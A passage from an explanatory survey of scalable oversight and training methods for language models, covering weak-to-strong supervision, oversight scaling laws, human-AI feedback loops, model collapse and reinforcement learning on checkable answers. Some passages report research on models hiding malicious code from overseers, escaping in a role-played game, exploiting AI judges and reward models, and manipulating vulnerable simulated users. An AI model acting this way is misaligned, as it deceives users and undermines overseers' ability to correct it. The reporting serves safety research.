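Burns and colleagues think this works because the student already has most of the relevant knowledge, so the labels only need to show it which task to do. In line with this, on many language tasks the largest models did about as well after seeing five correct examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning on correct answers. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a similar account for simplified networks, in which weak labels draw out knowledge the student gained in pretraining.

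The student may also improve on its teacher because it sees too few labels to copy the teacher exactly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses this possibility mathematically. If this explanation is right, more feedback could harm the student as well as help it. When the gap between student and teacher was large, OpenAI's students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the teacher's mistakes, even before they had seen every label once.

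In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show for a simple network that, under favourable conditions, the student's error can fall as the square of the teacher's. Cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to a hundredth. The paper also identifies conditions in which the student does not improve on its teacher.

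People may be worse at supervising superhuman models than the OpenAI experiment suggests, for two reasons. First, GPT-4 had never learned to imitate the small model, whereas models pretrained on human text are very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. A superhuman model might therefore learn to give the answer that a human supervisor would believe. Second, GPT-4's pretraining data probably included human answers to many similar questions. Nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to train on, so its superhuman knowledge could be harder to draw out.

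In other ways the experiment may be too pessimistic. The supervisor was far weaker than its student, while developers might move up in smaller steps, which improved results in chess. The supervisor also only labelled examples, whereas a person could question the model or read critiques of its answers. Burns and colleagues tested the worry about unseen answers on a small scale, with an image model that had seen no labels in pretraining. The model still did much better than its weak supervisor.

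The result on preferences is the most worrying for human feedback, because RLHF depends on a reward model that predicts preferences. The researchers concluded that RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied games in which one model, the guard, tries to oversee another that tries to defeat it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. If the guard's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the guard wins with probability

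p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

They then measured how these ratings change with models' general capability. In debates on one set of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. When models hid malicious behaviour in code, general capability helped the side hiding it more than the side looking for it. The effect of a widening capability gap therefore depends on the task, as it did for Burns and colleagues, whose larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks and less in chess.

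Developers might keep each gap in ability small by using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, but every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each of four oversight games when the final model's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. At that gap, the stronger model would win about ten of eleven comparisons. With the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding malicious code and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario.

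The 51.7% is barely better than chance, since a judge who flipped a coin would be right in half of all debates. The other figures are bad, but they don't apply directly to ordinary training. They come from lines fitted to the game results, and the stronger model had instructions to defeat its overseer, whereas a model that writes a poor history essay in ordinary training is usually not trying to deceive anyone.

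### Whether these methods extend human feedback or replace it

CriticGPT extends human feedback, since a person reads its critique and makes the final judgement, as does debate before a human judge. Both fit the narrow reading, in which people's own judgements are the only training signal, if people are allowed help. But the more the judge depends on the critic, the less the judgement is the person's own. If the critic misses a fault that the person couldn't have found, the person's approval adds nothing to the critic's check.

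Debate with an AI judge in place of a human one fits only the broad reading. Amplification also comes to rely less on human judgment over time. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a second model learned to imitate how the questions were split, and the researchers expected the main model eventually to help split questions and combine answers. People would have defined the goal through their early examples, but they would no longer judge most of the work.

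Weak-to-strong training is the best evidence here for the narrow reading, because a student surpassed its supervisor using only the supervisor's imperfect labels. But the ceiling in that experiment was the same student's performance when trained on correct answers. The labels brought out ability that the student already had from pretraining, so human labels could bring out superhuman ability only if something else had already produced it.

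There is also little sign that these methods account for the abilities of current models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that no leading AI laboratory has been documented using such oversight protocols in production. Laboratories may still use them, since they don't publish everything they do. Yang and colleagues describe a different trend in training, away from people judging each answer and towards tests, reward models and AI judges that can score many answers.

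Debate might still become part of that trend. Carro and colleagues describe two training experiments from 2026. In one, debate with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, models trained through debate exploited flaws in their reward less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback.

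## People and machines learning from each other, 2023–2026

Critiques and debates help a person judge individual answers, and they may also improve the person's own judgment. A programmer who has read a hundred of CriticGPT's reports may start to notice the same kinds of bugs without it. Her later ratings would then be more accurate, a model trained on them would be better, and she could learn something new from that model. If this reciprocal feedback works, people's current ability to judge does not permanently limit what they can teach a machine.

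### When the loop gains and when it stops

Suppose a model classifies messages correctly 80% of the time and an expert corrects its labels. She fixes half of its mistakes but also spoils 5% of its correct labels. The corrected labels are right 86% of the time. If the next model learns to match them, it starts at 86%, and the one after that at about 89%. In general, a model with accuracy q leads to labels with accuracy

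h(q) = 0.95q + 0.5(1 − q).

The gains stop where h(q) = q, at about 91%, because at that point she introduces as many errors as she fixes. Her corrections would lower a model that was already at 95% to about 93%.

More rounds with the same expert don't raise this ceiling, but a better expert does. If she learns from the model to fix 60% of its mistakes and spoil only 2% of its correct labels, the ceiling rises to about 97%. For that to happen, what she learns has to be true, and it has to show up in her next corrections. A programmer who has learned why a certain design fails can't pass that on by clicking a thumbs-down button. (The example also assumes that a model never does better than its labels, although some of the students in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments did.)

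In practice, the right answers may be unknown. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) considers a company that gives people a model's predictions and has to learn from what they do with them. It derives conditions under which this process settles close to the truth and conditions under which it moves further and further from it. The paper tests this theory on people who use a model's predictions to solve knapsack problems, in which they choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

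### Sorting messages from cybersecurity forums

In *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning*, Te'eni and colleagues (2023) deliberately built a loop of this kind. Their system, Fusion, classifies text messages. They developed it in two case studies of online forums, one about drug trafficking and the other about hacker attacks. A machine can process far more of these messages than an expert, but an expert is more likely to recognise what a coded phrase means in context.

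In each cycle, the model shows the expert its classifications and explains them. The expert learns from these and gives feedback, for instance by refining the keywords that mark a message as relevant. Both then use what they have learned in the next cycle. The researchers ran two experiments over eight cycles and tracked the expert's learning as well as the model's.

*Reciprocal learning in human–machine collaboration* (Nixdorf, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on systems in which people and machines learn from each other, reports that accuracy improved. A later study from the same group, *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues), reports that human–AI collaboration helped to detect threats more accurately and build an understanding of professional hackers.

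This is good evidence that people can run such a loop, but weaker evidence that reciprocity causes the gains. A classifier usually improves with more labels even if the person supplying them learns nothing. Isolating the effect would require comparing experts who see the model's explanations with experts who label the same messages without them. A careful expert with enough time could presumably classify most of these messages anyway, so better results mean faster or more consistent expert work and don't show a system moving beyond what experts can judge.

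The wider research is at a similar stage. Nixdorf and colleagues narrowed 118,543 search results to 72 publications in which a person and a machine both learn while working on a shared task. Almost half were mainly conceptual. The review sorts the human learning by a standard scale from education research, which runs from remembering facts, through applying and analysing them, to evaluating work and creating something new. Fourteen publications, including the one on Fusion, reached analysis. None aimed at evaluation or creation, although people would need to get better at evaluating superhuman work to give useful feedback on it.

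### What Go and chess players learned

Professional Go players have had superhuman programs to learn from since AlphaGo. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made. The quality of human play rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves tended to be better than earlier novel moves.

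Some of this may be memorisation, since a player can learn a program's usual openings by heart without understanding them. A better test is whether people can apply a machine's idea in positions they have not seen. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test with AlphaZero and four of the world's best chess players.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if another chess program got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves after training on examples of it. They never put the resulting concepts into words. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred line of play for the same puzzles, and finally solved new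 puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its bishop to a square where a pawn would chase it away, then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen immediately. This seemingly pointless detour lured the pawn forward and weakened the opponent's king, which in one line of play made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before seeing AlphaZero's play and two of four new ones afterwards. On a different concept, valuing space over material, another player found AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed it in the last.

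The percentages come from about a dozen puzzles per player in each round, so the fourth grandmaster's gain amounts to a single puzzle. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's lines, and the new puzzles may have been easier or harder than the old ones. Still, all four improved, and their comments suggest that they understood at least some of the plans. Schut and colleagues also report that in the final round, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a more familiar one.

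People can therefore learn from a superhuman machine. But AlphaZero and the strongest Go programs became superhuman through self-play, without learning from people who had learned from them. Even after their lessons, the grandmasters disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the puzzles, so it is hard to see how they could have helped it. If AlphaZero was usually right, their corrections would have made it worse, like the expert's corrections to the 95% model.

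Chess and Go also make it unusually easy to see that a strange idea is good. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (2025) concludes from an experiment and a simulation that people pass on a machine's strategy if it is non-trivial, learnable, and clearly advantageous. A Go player can check whether a strategy is advantageous by looking at the program's estimate of who is winning, but a historian has no comparable estimate for checking a chatbot's unusual explanation of the First World War.

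### Language games

Wen, Wan and Zhang (2025), in *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, want to extend the loop to everything people discuss. They observe that a deployed model produces new data, people or programs select some of it, and developers train the next model on the selection. They think this easily turns into a trap, because if users reward safe and expected answers, the model gives more of them, and the next round of data looks much like the last.

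They define the trap by how much the training data changes from one round to the next. If pₜ is the distribution of the data in round t and D measures how far two distributions differ, a model is in the trap when D(pₜ, pₜ₋₁) stays below a small threshold round after round. It escapes when the average difference over many rounds stays above a positive threshold.

Their proposed solution is the language game, which they take from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that the meaning of words lies in how people use them. A game has participants, which can be people or models, a shared conversation, a set of things each participant can do, a reward and some way for the situation to change. For example, two models might discuss what caused an outbreak of disease. One proposes a cause and the other looks for flaws in it. Then they swap, so each practises both inventing and testing explanations.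 The reward depends on logic, agreement with the facts and originality, so repeating the textbook explanation doesn't get full marks. Halfway through, they receive a surprising laboratory result that rules out the favourite theory, and they have to find a new one.

The paper calls these three devices role fluidity, reward variety and rule plasticity. It then describes a future in which billions of people around the world play such games with models. Models would combine ways of thinking from different cultures, crowds would be paid to check difficult proofs, and repeated debate would refine shared standards of truth. People would also discover the limits of their own ideas, and the data would never run out.

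Changing roles and tasks would plausibly make training data more varied. The argument that this would lead to superintelligence is much weaker, because the definition measures novelty, not improvement. A model that produced a new kind of gibberish every round would escape the trap. A model that got slightly better every round might never cross the threshold, even though many small improvements can add up to a large one. The reward would have to separate valuable novelty from nonsense, which brings back the problem of judging work that nobody can judge. Wen, Wan and Zhang themselves warn of ideas that look original but lack outside evidence, and they call for testing and peer review.

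The paper contains no experiment with a language game. In a table, the researchers themselves give language games top marks on every criterion, including diversity, feedback and scalability. The paper supports a claim about how multilingual models respond to combined Eastern and Western styles of reasoning by citing work from 2001, long before such models existed. The proposal is best read as a list of things to try. Because it allows models to play against each other and rewards to come from any source, success would support the broad reading of the scaling claim, not the narrow one.

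### Research by people and AI together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta, propose a loop with fewer, more expert participants. They object to the goal of AI that improves itself without people, and would rather developers build AI that is good at doing AI research with human researchers. The AI and the researchers would together choose problems, design tests, suggest new methods, run experiments and work out why something failed. Their findings would improve both the AI systems and the researchers' understanding.

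They give two main reasons, speed and safety. They point out that earlier leaps combined new data with a new method, such as a large collection of labelled images with the AlexNet network, or web text with the transformer. Each took people much effort and many dead ends. AI isn't yet mature enough to find such combinations by itself, they argue, and its strengths differ from people's, so the two should find them faster together. They also consider collaboration safer, because people who take part in every step have more chances to notice that the research is heading in a bad direction.

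Weston and Foerster recommend treating research collaboration as a skill that developers can train and test. AI became good at programming partly because developers built tests and training data for programming. Developers could do the same for finding a good research question or explaining an unexpected result to a colleague.

This position paper reports no experiment. To support its argument about speed, it would need to compare a mixed team with an autonomous system on the same research problem. That argument also holds only while AI can't do the research alone, and the two researchers expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. Human collaborators who understand less and less of the work will eventually slow it down. The safety argument could still hold, but people would then be accepting slower progress in exchange for more control, and the paper could no longer claim that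 co-improvement is both faster and safer.

The term "co-superintelligence" refers to AI helping people go beyond their current abilities, as well as to the AI's own abilities. A biologist who uses AI to solve a problem she could not have solved alone has gained by this standard, even if neither she nor the AI far exceeds the best people in nearly every field.

Weston and Foerster expect the collaboration to find "unknown new paradigm shifts which are currently missing", so they are not arguing that scaling and feedback are enough. If researchers and AI together invented a successor to the transformer, neither reading would cover it, even though people had given feedback at every stage.

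### Biases that pass back and forth

*Socioduality* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people and AI interact, points out that learning from each other can also lead to stagnation or divergence. People may learn something false from the machine and repeat it in their next feedback. *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (2016) modelled this possibility before chatbots were common, borrowing from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before.

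*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed that an AI can amplify a bias it learned from people and pass it on to others. In one experiment, people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. They chose "more sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. A new group of people then did the task and saw the network's opinions. Their rate of "more sad" answers rose from about 50% to about 56%.

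The network exaggerated the bias because doing so made its predictions more accurate. If the faces give few clues to how a person will answer, but people say "sad" slightly more often, the best guess in every doubtful case is "sad". Small biases in human feedback can therefore become large ones in the model, even if no one makes a mistake in training it. The effect was much weaker when people learned from other people instead of the network.

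The same research gives some support to the optimistic view of the loop, since people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves. But the benefit depends on the machine being right, because people seem to absorb its errors about as readily as its insights. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart from approval ratings alone.

### Model collapse

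A loop can also degrade without any bias. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. One passage began as a discussion of medieval church towers, but by the ninth generation the model was listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

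The cause is easiest to see with a very small training set. If one of 100 training sentences mentions the kakapo, a flightless parrot, then each sentence written by a model that learns the frequencies perfectly has a 1% chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of 100 new sentences does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on those new sentences will never mention the bird, and neither will its successors. If each model trains only on 100 sentences from the previous one, the chance that the kakapo has disappeared after ten generations is over 80%. In the long run, there is a 99% chance that it disappears and a 1% chance that every sentence mentions it.

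Real training sets are much larger, but they also contain many more rare facts and unusual ideas, which a system would need to go beyond what most people already know.

Developers don't have to discard the original text when they train on model-generated text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained successive models on data generated by earlier ones. The models got steadily worse when new data replaced the old each round, but adding the new data to the old prevented this collapse, both in language models and in models of images and molecules. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data are replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-round level if the data accumulate.

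In the kakapo example, keeping the original 100 sentences prevents the bird from ever disappearing from the training data. Its share still drifts as the model adds 100 new sentences per round, but each batch is a smaller part of the total than the last. The typical deviation from 1% stays below 0.8 percentage points, however many rounds follow. In Shumailov and colleagues' own experiments, keeping a random tenth of the original data left only minor damage.

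This reply seems right, and since developers do keep their old data, collapse is an unconvincing reason to expect progress to stop. But the reply only shows how to keep a model from getting worse. A model that keeps the kakapo at 1% has learned nothing new about kakapos. To improve, the loop needs new information. People may supply it by choosing the better outputs, correcting them or checking them against the world, but Shumailov and colleagues' loop had no such step.

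### Learning from users' conversations

Chatbot users often correct the answers they get, either directly ("no, I meant the figures for 2019") or by rephrasing the question. Unlike a rating, such a correction can explain what was wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for these signals in two large collections of real conversations. Training on the content of the corrections, and not only on whether the user seemed unhappy, improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. How useful a correction was also depended largely on the quality of the user's original request, which suggests that people who struggle to explain what they want at first also struggle when they correct the answer.

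Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), including Weston, got more encouraging results in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. In one of their methods, a model rewrites an answer using the user's next message and is then trained to prefer the new version over the old one. In another, a reward model takes account of what the user wanted in earlier conversations. Both methods made the model better at following instructions and adapting to individual users, and similar feedback also raised scores on reasoning tests. However, both studies used recorded conversations, so the people who made the corrections did not then learn from the improved model.

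The programming tool Cursor suggests the next piece of code and learns from whether programmers accept or ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the company releases a new version, collects reactions and trains on them within about two hours. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Programmers make better judges than most users because they soon find out whether the code works. But the training rewards suggestions that a programmer accepts at a glance, so it does little to encourage unfamiliar solutions that take ten minutes to understand.

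Training on user feedback also gives a model an incentive to change the users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everybody else. An average approval score over all users would hardly have revealed the problem.

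## Reasoning trained on answers that can be checked, 2024–2026

Users' corrections give a model a little more to learn from, but pretraining needs far more text, and the supply of human writing is limited. The Chinchilla formula implies that a developer with more compute should increase the training text in proportion to the model's size. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how long developers can keep finding enough text. In a 2024 revision, they put the pages that search engines list at about 510 trillion tokens. They think developers can train on 10 to 40% of web text without losing much quality, and that training on it repeatedly is equivalent to having three to five times as much. This gives a usable stock of roughly 400 trillion tokens.

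Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the group's own estimate, puts the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets at the time of the estimate held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend they would equal the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median estimate. At that rate, a stock ten times as large would last less than three years longer, so the uncertainty about its size has a limited effect on the date.

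Developers may run short of money or chips before they run out of text. A model trained on 400 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio would have 20 trillion parameters and need more than 80,000 times Chinchilla's compute. The 400-trillion-token estimate also leaves out private text, pictures, video and anything that models write. The experiments on model collapse suggest that a model's own text is of little use unless something adds information to it. An automatic check can add information by marking which of the model's answers are right.

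### Chain of thought and o1

A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token it writes. If it has to give the product of 17 and 24 at once, it can do very little computation to find 408. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it can work one step at a time and use its earlier results. In 2022, researchers at Google found that a few worked examples in the prompt get large models to write such steps, and that this greatly improves their answers to hard problems. Others found that adding "Let's think step by step" often works too. Both methods are forms of chain-of-thought prompting, which doesn't change the model's parameters or show whether the written steps are the process that produced the answer.

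In 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a long chain of thought before answering. It reported that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the rise of o1 and similar systems partly to verifiable rewards.

Computation at answer time thus became a second thing to scale. A model can use it to write a longer chain of thought, or to answer the same question many times and choose the most common answer. AlphaGo Zero had already shown how much such computation can matter, since it played far worse without search. The drawback is that the developer pays for this computation with every question, whereas it pays for pretraining only once.

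### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in much more detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from a model that had only been pretrained. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on written solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then an answer, without specifying how to reason.

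The model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program compared its mathematical answers with known results and ran its code against tests. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for following the required format, but not for the reasoning itself. The researchers avoided a learned reward model for these tasks because they had seen models exploit such rewards in long training runs. Over 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each, R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played against itself in three days.

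AIME 2024 is a hard American mathematics competition for school students in which every answer is a whole number. R1-Zero's score on it rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common answer from several attempts at each question raised the score to 86.7%.

R1-Zero's attempts also grew much longer. It began to check its work and try other approaches. An intermediate version stopped partway through some algebra, wrote "wait", and started again. At training step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both the length of the attempts and the score jumped. Part of the improvement therefore came from learning to use more computation per question.

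No person wrote reasoning for R1-Zero to copy at this stage, but its pretraining text presumably contained many worked solutions. Marking an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, so all 5.3 million marks together provided less than 700 kilobytes. R1-Zero must therefore have learned most of its mathematics before this stage.

It was also unpleasant to use because it mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought and did poorly at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for the public, went through further stages of training.

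| Stage | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Answers an AI judge preferred (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: answer checks only | 77.9% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| New start from thousands of examples of readable reasoning | 59.0% | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 74.0% | 70.7% | 55.8% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning and general text | 78.1% | 71.2% | 62.1% |
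| Final reinforcement learning, with preferences added (R1) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 87.6% |

Training on the readable examples doubled the model's preference score but left it well behind R1-Zero in mathematics, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the small number of examples. Training on checkable tasks then closed most of that gap. The final stage raised the preference score by 25 points but hardly changed the mathematics score, so training on checkable tasks and training on preferences evidently improved different things.

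DeepSeek even collected preferences from an earlier model instead of directly from people. The earlier model compared pairs of answers, and DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 of these comparisons. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model being trained could learn to exploit them, as in the over-optimisation experiments with RLHF.

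### Why some attempts have to succeed

DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimisation, scores each attempt against the others at the same question. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

As with the moon-landing answers, a positive advantage makes an attempt more likely and a negative advantage makes it less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

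If all eight attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the question then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. The same is true if all eight succeed. All eight are most likely to fail on the hardest questions, from which the model has the most to learn.

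How often a group of attempts contains a success depends on what the model could do beforehand. If it solves a problem 15.6% of the time, as R1-Zero did on average at the start, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 93% of the time. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance falls to 1.6%. Turing's child, who had to discover a poem by guessing, would also have rarely succeeded. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves only because one side wins every game of self-play, however badly both play.

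This formula lacks a signal when every attempt fails, but not all reinforcement learning does. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, gave each failure a score of −1 without subtracting the group's mean. Training on a group of eight failures then makes all eight attempts less likely and shifts probability to other attempts, but it doesn't indicate which of those would succeed.

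### Sharpening or new ability

If a model learns only from problems it can already sometimes solve, training might only make it solve them more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained on checkable answers solved more problems on a single attempt than the base models they started from, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

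Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its success rate over many attempts. In a made-up example, a model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises A to 60% and lowers B to zero, so the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model never solves B.

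Many attempts also make lucky guesses more likely. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 tries on about 23% of problems. Yue and colleagues therefore manually read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 difficult school problems that the base model had solved, at least one of its chains of thought was sound. The base model could also plausibly have written the trained model's chains of thought. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did enable models to solve problems that the base model could not.

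Further evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who report that even random rewards, or rewards for format alone, can improve some models' scores. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so these models must already have had the ability.

The best-known reply, *ProRL* (2025) by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that ordinary training runs stop too soon. Yang and colleagues summarise its results as lasting gains on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) adds that the gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, in particular puzzles in which letters form a picture.

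*RL Grokking Recipe* also describes a clearer case. On one family of programming puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. After training in stages, it solved all of them. The first stage gave partial credit, so failed attempts could still earn different rewards, which the group-relative formula requires to produce a training signal. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images never solved mazes with two turns in up to 512 attempts, but succeeded about 10% of the time after training that included simpler mazes.

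Neither result proves that the base model had zero chance of solving these problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing in all of 256 attempts. But going from no successes in 128 attempts to solving the entire family of problems is a much larger change than "sharpening" suggests.

Both sides may be partly right. Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems during training. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the base model could, so the total fell. They attribute the drop to continued training on problems the model can already solve. One success in eight attempts suggests that a model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256, yet training keeps reinforcing its most common solution and makes others less likely. When they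 trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did on difficult tests.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) had already proposed that early training narrows what a model can solve and prolonged training widens it, which would reconcile the two sides. Chen and colleagues saw the opposite order in their runs, where most of the newly solvable problems appeared early and the losses built up later. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the success rate within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They trained on the same set of about 7,500 problems throughout, which may be why more training did not help.

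Cai and colleagues returned to the problems on which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they added a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or beyond the limit of the model's ability, then continued reinforcement learning. The success rate within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that a model can exceed its original limit, but the improvement came from the teacher's solutions, not from checking answers.

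Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which parts of an answer training changes. On 120 AIME problems, training raised a small model's single-attempt score from 10.0% to 19.3%, but with 256 attempts the base and trained models both scored about 61%. The researchers then had the base model write answers, replacing its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain.

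Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its score by more than half. The trained model had learned which word to choose at particular points, and the base model did not gain that ability by copying its habits indiscriminately. With 256 attempts, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, clearly more than the trained model alone, though its lead over the base model may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results do not show that training created lines of reasoning the base model could not have produced.

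The distinction between sharpening and new ability also becomes less clear for long problems. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will complete the solution 12% of the time. Sharpening each step has then let the model solve a problem that it could not, in practice, solve before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that training on solvable sub-tasks builds chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning combined skills well only when earlier training had already taught the separate skills.

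*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to the task. That fits nearly all of these results, though most of the experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the one behind R1-Zero. Training on checkable answers can probably take a model well past what it could do before, as long as it can achieve partial success at each stage, which requires someone or something to supply problems of the right difficulty.

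### From supplied answers to self-made tasks

R1-Zero's mathematics training used no human reasoning, but each question came with an answer, so the training is on the lowest level of Yang and colleagues' five-level ladder.

| Level | Who or what judges an attempt | Where the tasks come from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | An answer, test or rating supplied for each task | People | R1-Zero's mathematics |
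| L1 | A reusable judge based on human standards | People | A reward model, or an AI judge with a list of criteria |
| L2 | The model's confidence, agreement among its answers, a reference text, or what happens when something runs | People | A proof checker that accepts or rejects a proof |
| L3 | Any of these | Largely the system itself, within goals that people set | Agent World Model, which writes databases, tools and tasks for practice |
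| L4 | A judge that improves along with the model | The system itself | None yet; people keep only the goals, safety limits and audits |

The levels describe who does the work, and a higher level is not necessarily better. A proof checker is much more trustworthy than a model's confidence in its own answer, though both are at L2. Yang and colleagues see four main risks as people do less of the work: reward hacking, feedback drift, curriculum collapse and environment errors.

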